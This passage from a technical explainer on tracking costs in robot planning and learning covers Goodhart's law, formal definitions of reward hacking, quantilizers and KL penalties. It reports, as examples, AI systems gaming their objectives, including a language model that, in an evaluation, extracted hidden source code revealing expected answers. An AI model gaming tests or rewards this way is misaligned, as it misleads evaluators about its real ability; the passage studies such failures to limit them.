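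The alternatives to tracking were also weaker than they could have been. The contouring planner penalised distance from the centre of the track, which is a poor racing line. The learned policy had no map and trained for only 50,000 steps, while Czechmanowski and colleagues trained theirs for 120 million. Nor did its reward measure racing performance directly. It was

$$r=1-|u_{\text{policy}}-u_{\text{tracker}}|$$

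so, apart from a bonus for finishing a lap and a penalty for crashing, the policy earned reward for choosing the same steering and speed as the tracking controller. The lap times thus compare a tracker with a policy that had learned to imitate it.

Evans and colleagues had a good reason to reward imitation. Policies trained on progress along the track covered only about half a lap on average, while those trained with the imitation reward covered about 90% of a lap after some 15,000 steps. Within that budget, an expert's actions were a much better training signal. Song and colleagues and Czechmanowski and colleagues both trained fast policies with progress rewards, but their training set-ups were different too, so the amount of training may not be the whole explanation.

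*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) warns that such differences in preparation can produce misleading conclusions about learned and classical controllers. It compared the two types on a drone with a fixed arm that had to track a moving target position. The classical controller settled with a smaller error, but the learned one responded better to rapid changes.

The advantage of tracking on the small race cars also depended on friction. On the Austrian circuit, Evans and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0. At 0.5, the most slippery setting, contouring control took about 19 s per lap and the tracker about 22 s. At 1.0, both took about 17 s.

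When Evans and colleagues replaced the car's true position with an estimate from the laser scanner, the tracker still completed laps at every friction level, but contouring control did so only up to a friction coefficient of 0.6. They attribute this to the contouring planner's higher speeds, which made it more vulnerable to position errors. In the drone study, tracking MPC had faster laps but a lower success rate. In both studies, the controller that left less margin failed when conditions got worse, whether or not it tracked more closely.

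This suggests that the margin in the reference is an important condition, and the drone work partly tests this. Song and colleagues report that an earlier team also tracked minimum-time trajectories with a real drone, but computed them for less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every flight succeeded, with a lap time of 6.12 s. The gate-progress policy averaged 5.35 s but completed only 85% of its real flights. A tracking controller can therefore be reliable on a real drone if its reference is slow enough to leave thrust for corrections, though here its lap time was about 14% longer than the policy's.

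## How does this relate to reward hacking and Goodhart's law?

Tracking error can stop being a reliable measure of task success once a planner or learning algorithm minimises it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In the best-known examples, optimisation finds an unforeseen trick, but minimising tracking error as far as possible usually produces a rigid copy of the expert. For the same reason, staying close to an expert can protect against reward hacking when another objective is flawed.

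The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state his law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reward hacking is this failure in a system that optimises a reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

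### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose an engineer compares many controllers by tracking score, and the score equals task performance plus unrelated variation, each following a bell curve of the same width. Controllers that score 4 points above the mean will then average only 2 points above the mean in task performance. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it's mild, because a higher score still tends to mean better performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since an engineer can discount high scores for the expected noise.

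Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Strong optimisation leads to states unlike those where anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal, and the link may not hold there. For example, a robot that stumbles up a ramp would probably do better with its feet nearer the demonstrator's footprints, but on a steep ramp, Zhuang and colleagues' planner kept the feet too close to those footprints and the box stalled. According to *Embedded Agency*, such breakdowns are sharp and often come with little or no warning.

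Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Dauner and colleagues' network similarly raised a path's closeness score by changing only the part that the car never drove. A robot can also match a demonstrator's lean without pushing any harder, even though the person leaned because the box was heavy.

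Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. A planner only minimises its cost function, so this variant doesn't occur inside the controller, but it can occur among the people who build controllers. If a contest scores closeness to a human path, entrants have a reason to raise that score even if the driving doesn't improve. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them.

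### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{track}}(\pi)$ its tracking return, which is the tracking cost with its sign flipped. The two objectives are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{track}}(\pi)<J_{\text{track}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)>J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

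In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves tracking and makes the task result worse.

For example, suppose a box 40 cm wide stands 20 cm to the left of its position in the recording. The tracking term measures only the robot's sideways position, and the task return is the distance the box moves towards the mark, up to 3 m.

| Policy | Where the robot pushes | Tracking error | Distance the box moves |
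|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 cm left of the recorded path, missing the box | 60 cm | 0 m |
| B | 20 cm left, at the centre of the box | 20 cm | 3 m |
| C | On the recorded path, catching a corner of the box | 0 cm | 0.5 m |

Moving from A to B improves both measures. Moving from B to C removes the remaining tracking error but loses most of the task return. An engineer who saw only the first change would conclude that tracking was a good proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward likewise rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

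Whether the objectives are hackable depends on which policies are available. If the robot could only choose between A and B, or between A and C, better tracking would always mean a better result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true objective. This no longer holds once the set includes all stochastic policies. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the task does, unless either the proxy or the task objective ranks every policy equally.

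A mixing argument shows why. Suppose tracking and task return agree on which policy is best and which is worst, and a mixture picks one of the two at random at the start. Suppose a third policy tracks as well as a mixture that picks the best policy 60% of the time, but its task return only matches that of a mixture that picks it 30% of the time. The third policy then tracks better than a 45% mixture but does worse at the task. Whenever the two percentages differ, some mixture between them produces the same disagreement. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose afresh in every state, and show that it still holds when the set contains only policies close to the best.

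By this standard, almost every tracking term is hackable, though a task reward with potential-based shaping is not, at least over the full problem. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition requires only that a bad pair exists, and an optimiser may never come across it.

### Is tracking an ordinary proxy?

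The argument that tracking fails like any other proxy has four premises:

1. The designer wants the task done, and wants the robot to resemble the expert only as a means to that end.
2. In the situations that engineers have checked, lower tracking error goes with better task performance.
3. Some motions available to the robot track better but do worse at the task.
4. The optimiser finds such a motion, and tracking counts for enough that it chooses it.

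If all four are true, the robot scores well on its stated objective while failing at the intended one, which is reward hacking.

Sometimes the designer wants the motion to resemble the demonstration. An animator who needs a character to perform a recorded cartwheel cares about the cartwheel itself, so tracking error is close to the task objective. Tracking error is further from the objective when a robot pushes a box, because the goal is to move the box.

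Tracking is a proxy rather than simply a bad cost because tracking error is linked to performance. The driving research supports this link more strongly among versions of one design than between different designs. Given the result of Skalse and colleagues, there are almost certainly motions that track the demonstration better but perform worse.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the optimiser will choose one of those motions. When a planner also has a task objective, a small tracking weight prevents large losses. When tracking is the whole objective, nothing rewards the robot for completing the task, so Peng and colleagues' imitation-only policies rarely hit a target that had moved. The argument therefore applies best when tracking dominates the objective and the situation differs from the recording.

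### Why close tracking usually ends in copying

Tracking error can't fall below zero. If the tracking term covers the whole state, zero error means the robot reproduces the recording. An engineer can therefore see the most extreme result in advance by playing the recording. The boat game had no such endpoint, and nobody had watched the highest-scoring behaviour before the program found it.

Large language models show that the problem is still serious for open-ended scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them, with a 95% confidence interval from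 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR considers none of these figures robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The task's designers hadn't intended this route to a high score, whereas a motion gets a perfect tracking score only by matching one that the designer has already recorded.

Staying close to the expert can also limit how much worse the robot does than the expert. Suppose the task return depends only on the tracked states, and each 1 cm of error changes it by at most 0.5 points. A robot that stays within 4 cm of the expert then scores at most 2 points less than the expert, and closer tracking reduces this possible loss. But the expert's own return may be far below the best possible, and the limit is of little use where the return changes abruptly, as at the edge of a drone gate.

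The reply that tracking merely leads to copying can fail in several ways:

- The tracking term may leave out part of the state. If it covers only the robot's joints, a robot can perform the whole push beside the box with zero error. Peng and colleagues' fallen characters, which mimed the rest of the motion on the ground, exploited a similar gap.
- The state weights may be badly chosen. With a weight of 40 on the box's position, a tracking cost of 0.01 at one step means that the box is within 1.6 cm of its reference. With a weight of 0.1, the same cost allows it to be 32 cm off.
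- The reference may be infeasible. The optimiser then has to choose a compromise that nobody has watched in advance. If the recorded pelvis floats 30 cm too high, for instance, the robot might rise onto its toes or start hopping.
- The environment may have changed. The robot can then copy the expert perfectly and still fail, as policy C does with the displaced box.

### Choosing among plans the expert might use

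Copying a demonstration helps when the task objective is flawed. In the throwing task, the policy trained without imitation ran at its target with the ball instead of throwing it. A reward for matching a recorded pitch would have made this shortcut score lower.

Jessica Taylor proposed a general method of this kind, called a quantilizer, in 2016. *New paper* (2015), an announcement of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. If its objective covers nothing else, the agent has no reason to avoid causing a market crash.

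A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the range of plans an expert might use. It ranks the plans by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, as the LessWrong forum post *When to use quantilization* explains. With 1,000 equally likely plans and $q=10\%$, it picks at random from the top 100.

No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost $c$ that the objective leaves out and that is never negative, it follows that

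$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the expert's pushes knocks over a bystander, and those pushes score best on the stated objective. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan knocks someone over every time. A quantilizer with $q=10\%$ does so at most once in 100 pushes. It also scores lower than the planner, because its average score is only the average of the top 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 1.75 standard deviations above the expert's average.

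The guarantee is only useful if the expert rarely causes the hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may leave some failures out of an objective, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. The post also argues, crediting V. Kosoy, that quantilizing gives the best possible worst-case guarantee if nothing else is known about the hidden cost.

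A simple sampling planner can have a similar guarantee. If it draws 30 plans from the expert's distribution and executes the best, it can execute a harmful plan only if one is among the 30, so the risk is at most 30 times the expert's. This bound no longer holds if the planner draws new batches around the best plans, as the cross-entropy method does. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Three separate choices with $q=10\%$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely, which removes all the protection in the bystander example.

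### Penalties on divergence from a base policy

A softer approach lets the system choose any behaviour but charges it for moving away from a base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe its standard use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers train a language model to maximise a reward $U$ learned from people's judgements, with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

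$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[U(\pi)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical, and $\beta$ sets how much any difference counts.

This penalty is exactly a quadratic tracking cost when the robot's motion and the expert's are both normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If their means differ by $e$, the KL divergence is $\tfrac12e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$, so the penalty equals a tracking term with $wQ=\tfrac12\beta\,\Sigma^{-1}$. If the expert's hands vary by 5 cm between demonstrations and the torso by 20 cm, the hands get 16 times the weight of the torso. Bryson's rule sets weights in a similar way, but uses the largest acceptable error instead of the expert's variation. A single recording isn't enough to set these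 weights because it doesn't show how much the expert's motion varies between demonstrations.

### Closeness in states and closeness in actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

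In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate in ordinary human driving, but the policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Whether tracking counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. If the base policy is the expert, a perfect copy in an unchanged environment earns the same reward as the expert, so it can't be reward hacking. A perfect expert's tracking reward is also constant, so its correlation with anything is undefined. But if the base policy is an older controller that moves the displaced box 2 m, and tracking and success correlate in its runs, then policy C, which moves the box 0.5 m, counts as reward hacking.

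The definition leads to a bound. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $\Delta$ its gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right]$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each combination of state and action. The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A new policy can raise the average of the unrelated part only by changing which states and actions it visits, and $\chi^2$ limits how much it can gain that way. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

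With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.5 and $\chi^2=0.25$, the true reward rises by at least $(0.5-0.3)/0.8=0.25$ standard deviations. With $\chi^2=1$ and the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.125, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that closeness in states protects better than closeness in actions because small differences in actions can accumulate. A robot whose every step lands 1 cm further left than the expert's is 3 m off course after 300 steps. In their simulated diabetes task, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy each time. This saved money but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

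They tested this with learned policies in simulation, without planners. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, close in actions | Proxy, close in states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
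| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Both penalties in the table use $\chi^2$, and both prevented the collapse seen with the proxy alone. In pandemic control and insulin dosing, however, keeping actions close did not improve on the base policy. In a fifth task, which uses a language model, the two kinds of closeness are equivalent. The $\chi^2$ penalty raised the score there from 16.37 to 16.94, and the usual KL penalty to 16.81.

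A tracking term usually compares states without actions. In the matching experiment, closeness in states alone beat closeness in actions on three of the four tasks, but in traffic it scored −2.18 and barely improved on the base policy. For every method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. But they find that penalties on occupancy work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice does less harm.

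### Rare and extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has rare but enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when such errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies achieve no more of it than the base policy does.

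The policy does this by making an extreme error slightly more likely. In each row below, the change raises the average error by at least about 10.

| Chance of an error above $t$ | $t$ | New chance | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | about $10^{430}$ |
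| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | larger still |

With a heavy tail, a more extreme error gives the same gain with less KL divergence. The $\chi^2$ divergence rises, so the $\chi^2$ penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would deter a shift toward more extreme errors. However, their bound assumes that the proxy has finite variance, and some heavy-tailed errors have no finite variance.

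Light-tailed error can still lead to a poor result if it depends on the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility, provided that utility has no upper limit. But suppose the errors average zero and occur only when the true utility is mediocre. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre outcomes whose errors raised their scores, and choosing them yields no more than average utility.

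El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards from two learned reward models for language models and found them consistent with light tails. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, though a stronger search might find worse cases. They also think the reward models' errors probably depend on the true utility, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with these rewards works as well as it does.

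### What applies to a quadratic tracking cost

A planner with a quadratic tracking cost doesn't get the quantilizer's guarantee, because it executes its chosen plan with certainty, however unlikely the expert was to use it. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to a single recording either. A recording gives zero probability to every state the expert didn't visit, so the $\chi^2$ divergence is infinite as soon as the robot leaves the recorded path. Both results could apply if engineers had enough demonstrations to estimate a distribution and kept the controller's behaviour within it.

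Kwa and colleagues' construction doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on exploiting an error only rarely. A planner that commits to one plan has to pay the full tracking cost of an extreme plan. Let $U(p)$ be the score of plan $p$ on a flawed objective, $T(p)$ its tracking cost before weighting, and $r$ a reference that the robot can follow exactly. The planner could have copied the reference, so its choice must satisfy $U(p)-wT(p)\ge U(r)$, and therefore

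$$T(p)\;\le\;\frac{U(p)-U(r)}{w}$$

Suppose no plan can outscore the expert by more than 100 points before tracking is counted, and the tracking term subtracts 400 points per square metre of squared error. The sum of squared errors is at most 0.25 m², so the robot never strays more than 50 cm from the reference. But if a fault in the simulator gives 10,000 points to a plan that leaves the path by 1 m at a single step, the tracking term subtracts only 400 points and the planner chooses that plan. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe.

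If the flawed score is capped, the soft tracking penalty puts a firm limit on distance from the demonstration. The limit covers only the variables with a nonzero weight in $Q$, so the planner can still exploit a fault that involves an untracked variable.

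## How can the benefit be kept and the bias limited?

Engineers can limit the bias by restricting when, where or how strongly the tracking term acts. Each method removes a different part of the bias, and most also reduce the benefit of tracking. Of the experiments below, *SPIDER* uses a planner, *PushMimic* plans its references and then trains a policy on them, and the others only train policies.

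### Fading the weight, or only starting from the expert

The engineer can fade the term by running the planner with a large $w$, then repeatedly restarting the search from the latest result with a smaller $w$. The last search has to use $w=0$, which leaves only the task objective, because even a small weight leaves a small bias. A simpler option is to set $w=0$ throughout and use the demonstration only as the initial plan.

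The table shows the difference in task loss for a planner that moves downhill on the earlier cost with two valleys, $f(x)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3x$. In the last column, the tracking term with $w=2$ ignores errors up to 0.3.

| Expert's position | Constant $w=2$ | $w$ fades from 2 to 0 | Start at the expert, $w=0$ | Tolerance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 or 0.88, depending on the start |
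| +0.8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Fading the tracking weight removes the bias within a valley of the task cost, so the expert's demonstration only has to be in the same valley as the best plan, not close to that plan as a constant weight requires. A demonstration in the wrong valley still leads the planner there.

Starting the search from the expert's demonstration works just as well in this example, but it's harder to do with a robot. A human recording contains no motor commands, and a simulated robot that receives the converted joint angles as targets may fall within a second. The search then starts from a failed plan, and the cost has no term to pull it back towards the demonstration.

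Fading the tracking weight requires several searches instead of one, which is easier to accommodate in an offline optimiser than in an MPC controller. At $w=0$, the planner also loses any protection the tracking term gave against model errors and any information it provided from beyond the horizon. A terminal cost based on the expert's cost-to-go can replace some of that information.

*SPIDER* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fades a contact constraint instead of the tracking weight. Its offline sampling planner converts human motions into commands for robot hands and humanoids by minimising the squared errors of the robot and the object, plus control effort. Early in the search, a virtual constraint holds the object to the robot's fingers at the points the demonstrator touched, which makes it easier to find plans with the same grip. The planner then gradually loosens the constraint so that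 real contact forces have to hold the object instead.

Contact guidance raised the score for how closely the object followed its reference, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 48.8 to 56.9 on one dataset of hand motions, but only from 56.9 to 57.7 on another. It also cut the speed from about 6 frames per second to 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the dataset. Since the comparison removes the guidance completely, it doesn't show whether loosening the constraint works better than keeping it fixed. Pan and colleagues left the guidance out when they converted 3,827 demonstrations from four other datasets, because noisy recordings can give unreliable contact signals.

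The closest test of using a demonstration only as a starting point comes from learned policies. In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated hand, each on a single human motion of a few seconds. In tracking episodes, they rewarded the policy for following the motion closely. In goal episodes, they started the policy from a randomly altered frame of the motion and rewarded it for bringing the object to a randomly altered goal and for moving the wrist towards its own goal, but not for matching the demonstrated finger motion.

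| Training episodes | Trained motion | Similar, unseen motions | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Tracking only | 97% | 32% | 15% |
| Both | 97% | 80% | 52% |

The first two result columns show how much of the motion the policy completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20° off. The last column shows how many of ten consecutive goals the policy reached.

Start states from the demonstration were not enough for this task. They include where the hand was but not how to move it, so a planner that starts from a full sequence of actions might do better. Combining both kinds of episode worked best overall. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, it can learn to track the recording in one situation and depart from it in another. But an earlier policy that Kuang and colleagues fine-tuned for reaching goals reached all ten goals in 32% of trials, compared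 with 27% for the combined method.

### Tolerance bands

A tolerance band ignores errors smaller than a width $\delta$, like the dead zone that Zhuang and colleagues used for foot positions. For the car with a best speed of $g=10$ m/s and an expert speed of $r=8$ m/s, the task loss becomes

$$\left(\frac{w}{1+w}\right)^2\max(|g-r|-\delta,\,0)^2$$

At $w=10$, the loss is 3.31 without a band, 0.83 with a band of 1 m/s and zero with a band of 2 m/s. The band removes all the bias only if it's at least as wide as the gap between the expert and the best plan. The engineer rarely knows this gap, but may know which quantities should change.

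Inside the band, the term has no slope or curvature, so it does not guide the planner. With the expert at −0.8 in the two-valley example, the band includes the best point and excludes the hill, so the planner finds the best point from any starting point. With the expert at 0, the band includes the top of the hill, and the planner can again end up on either side of it.

A tolerance band can also leave a failure unpenalized. If the reference moves a box by 8 cm and the tolerance is 10 cm, a box that never moves has no tracking cost. In *LYRIC*, Han, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated characters to carry objects, and they added a complementary check because an object that stayed still remained within the error limit when the planned movement was small.

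*DEXPLORE* (Xu, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limit on deviation from the demonstration during training. Its policies control simulated robot hands and learn from 658 recorded human motions with 51 objects. An attempt ends when the hand or the object exceeds the limit. The limit starts loose and stays proportional to the share of attempts that still fail at that point in the motion. A limit that started at 20 cm, for example, would be 10 cm once half the attempts succeeded. The policy can therefore find a workable grasp before it has to follow the demonstration more precisely.

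The method also reduces the weight on the hand's pose near the object. The weight is full when the hand in the demonstration is at least 20 cm away, a quarter at 5 cm, and zero at contact. This lets the robot grasp the object in a way that suits its own fingers. The table compares the full method with a version without this reduction.

| Robot hand | Version | Success rate | Object position error, all frames | Object position error, successful attempts |
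|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire | Without the method | 29.9% | 2.59 cm | 3.88 cm |
| Inspire | With the method | 87.7% | 3.65 cm | 3.77 cm |
| Allegro | Without the method | 29.9% | 3.68 cm | 4.19 cm |
| Allegro | With the method | 78.7% | 4.06 cm | 4.48 cm |

The version that failed 70% of the time had the lower average error over all frames. Xu and colleagues explain that failed attempts mostly consist of approaching the object, which is easy to track. Choosing by average error would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The comparison tests the changing range and the distance-dependent weights together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

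The changing range helps the policy explore, but it doesn't remove the bias as fading does, because tracking gets stricter as training succeeds. The object also has to follow its recorded path throughout, so the method mainly helps when the demonstrated hand movements are wrong for the robot but the object's path is right.

### Gates that switch tracking off

An engineer can use a gate to set the tracking weight to zero in phases where the demonstration is unreliable. This removes the bias in those phases, but the engineer then has to supply another objective to guide the motion.

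In *LYRIC*, the unreliable phase is contact. Motion-capture systems often record finger positions poorly when a hand touches an object, so a character that copies them may not hold the object securely. Han and colleagues compute a gate $\eta$ for each hand from the contacts in the recording. It is 0 away from contact and rises to 1 during contact. They apply it as follows:

- They multiply the tracking cost of the fingers and wrist by $1-\eta$.
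- They multiply a separate grasp cost by $\eta$, so that it takes over as finger tracking fades.
- They reduce tracking less at the elbow, still less at the shoulder, and least at the upper trunk.
- They keep the full tracking cost for the object and the rest of the body.

The grasp cost depends on the object's local thickness. For a thin part such as a handle, it favours contacts on opposite sides, with the thumb opposing the fingers. For a broad surface, it favours contacts spread across the hand.

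In a comparison of learned policies on simulated characters, removing the gate from the full method lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 59.9%. It also lowered the average tracking error, from 8.17 to 7.49 cm for the body and from 13.55 to 12.32 cm for the object. The policies without the gate lasted slightly less time on average, so some of the difference in error may come from which parts of the motions they reached.

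Success also fell to 59.2% when Han and colleagues removed the grasp cost. This fits the idea that another objective must replace tracking when a gate is used. However, the replacement can also be a poor proxy. A score for spread fingers alone would reward a hand that hovered above the object, so Han and colleagues multiply it by a measure of contact.

The engineer also has to decide whether the gate follows the recording or the robot's actual distance from the object. If the gate follows the recording, a robot that reaches the object late may lose finger guidance before it makes contact. Using the actual distance opens the gate at the right moment, but the robot may stay near the object to avoid the tracking cost. Xu and colleagues avoid that incentive by calculating their weights from the reference alone.

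### Letting the timing vary

If the planner also chooses its progress along the reference, as in contouring control, it is not penalized for doing the right motion at a different pace. The engineer then needs to add a minimum speed or a reward for progress, because otherwise the planner can stay at an easy point of the reference forever.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, apply this idea to learned policies with a method called AdaMimic. They start with one recording, such as a jump of 1.1 m, and select a few key moments, including take-off and landing. To request a longer jump, they move the landing position and the frames after it. They reward the policy for matching joint angles throughout the motion, but for matching global positions only at the key moments.

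They first train the policy with fixed timing, then freeze it and train two more networks, one to speed up or slow down the reference and one to adjust the robot's actions to match. The motion can slow to a quarter of its recorded speed but can't stop. The table compares three policies. The real-robot figures cover the harder jump lengths, heights and hitting distances.

| Policy | Simulated success | Position error at key moments | Success on the real robot |
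|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the original recording | 86.8% | 352 mm | not reported |
| Edited reference, fixed timing | 85.7% | 200 mm | 22 of 30 |
| Edited reference, flexible timing | 86.8% | 95 mm | 28 of 30 |

Flexible timing halved the position error but hardly changed the simulated success rate. This may be because the definition of success allows an average body error of up to 1 m at each key moment. A policy that ignored every requested change also scored 86.8%, and it outscored the full method on the difficult simulated cases, 81.0% to 74.2%. For the high jump, the requested heights ranged from 0.05 to 0.6 m, so a robot that always jumped the original 0.2 m was never more than 0.4 m from its target.

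The real-robot tests are better evidence of a benefit. Successes rose from 2 of 6 to 5 of 6 on difficult long jumps, and from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6 on difficult high jumps. But the samples are small, and the second training stage also changes the robot's actions, so timing alone may not explain the improvement.

Flexible timing also made learning harder. Simulated success fell to 77.8% when Huang and colleagues updated the original policy along with the two additional networks, but freezing the policy first avoided this.

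### Adapting the reference before tracking it

When a recording was made with a different body, object or slope, an engineer can change the reference to suit the new situation and then track it closely. This reduces the bias caused by the mismatch, but it requires more planning and some knowledge of how the motion should change.

Repairing a faulty reference can matter more than changing its weights. Pan and colleagues trained policies to pick up a cup by tracking a motion reconstructed from video. The hand had partly blocked the camera's view, so the cup drifted out of the hand in the reconstruction. Average task progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 with this reference and 0.99 with a version corrected by the *SPIDER* planner. Both averages cover seven training runs with identical settings and only imitation rewards, so the improvement came from the reference.

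In their ramp experiments, Zhuang and colleagues adapted a usable level-ground push to new conditions by planning 176 versions of it, one for each combination of 11 box masses and 16 slopes. Each version took about 9 minutes to plan, so one computer planning them in turn would need about 26 hours. Adding a third property with ten values would increase the total to about 11 days.

The policy receives only the original motion, but its training reward measures how well it tracks a version planned for the current box mass and slope. It therefore has to infer these conditions from how the box and its own body respond. In simulation, it reproduced 99% of the planned motions' change in torso lean with slope and 83% of their change with mass. A policy trained only on the level-ground motion reproduced 28% of the change with slope and leaned slightly less for heavier boxes.

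A real robot showed the same behaviour on a treadmill inclined at 10°. When the researchers increased the box's mass from 10 to 19 kg during a push, the torso's average lean rose from 46.8° to 52.8°. Across nine runs, the robot pushed for 8.5 minutes without falling.

The planner's cost includes a target for forward torso lean, which the designers' formula increases for steeper slopes and heavier boxes. The planner therefore did not find this posture entirely on its own. On a 15° ramp, raising the box's mass from 5 to 15 kg increases the target by 15°, and the planned lean rose by 15.7°. The physics simulation ensured that the motion was feasible, but much of the change may have come from the formula.

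Adapting the reference also keeps the expert's other habits. The planner still tracks the original path of the box, so adapting a slow demonstration produces 176 references that are also slow.

### Testing a tracking term

The following test procedure is for a planner that combines a task objective with a tracking term. It is an inference from the theory and experiments above, and none of the cited works proposes it as a whole.

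The designer should first define success without using the reference, for example as the box ending within 10 cm of the mark. The designer should then record both success and tracking error for every run, including failed runs. If error and success both fall, the tracking term is too strong or measures the wrong quantities. The error should be measured over the same part of the motion in every run, to avoid the misleading averages seen in *DEXPLORE*.

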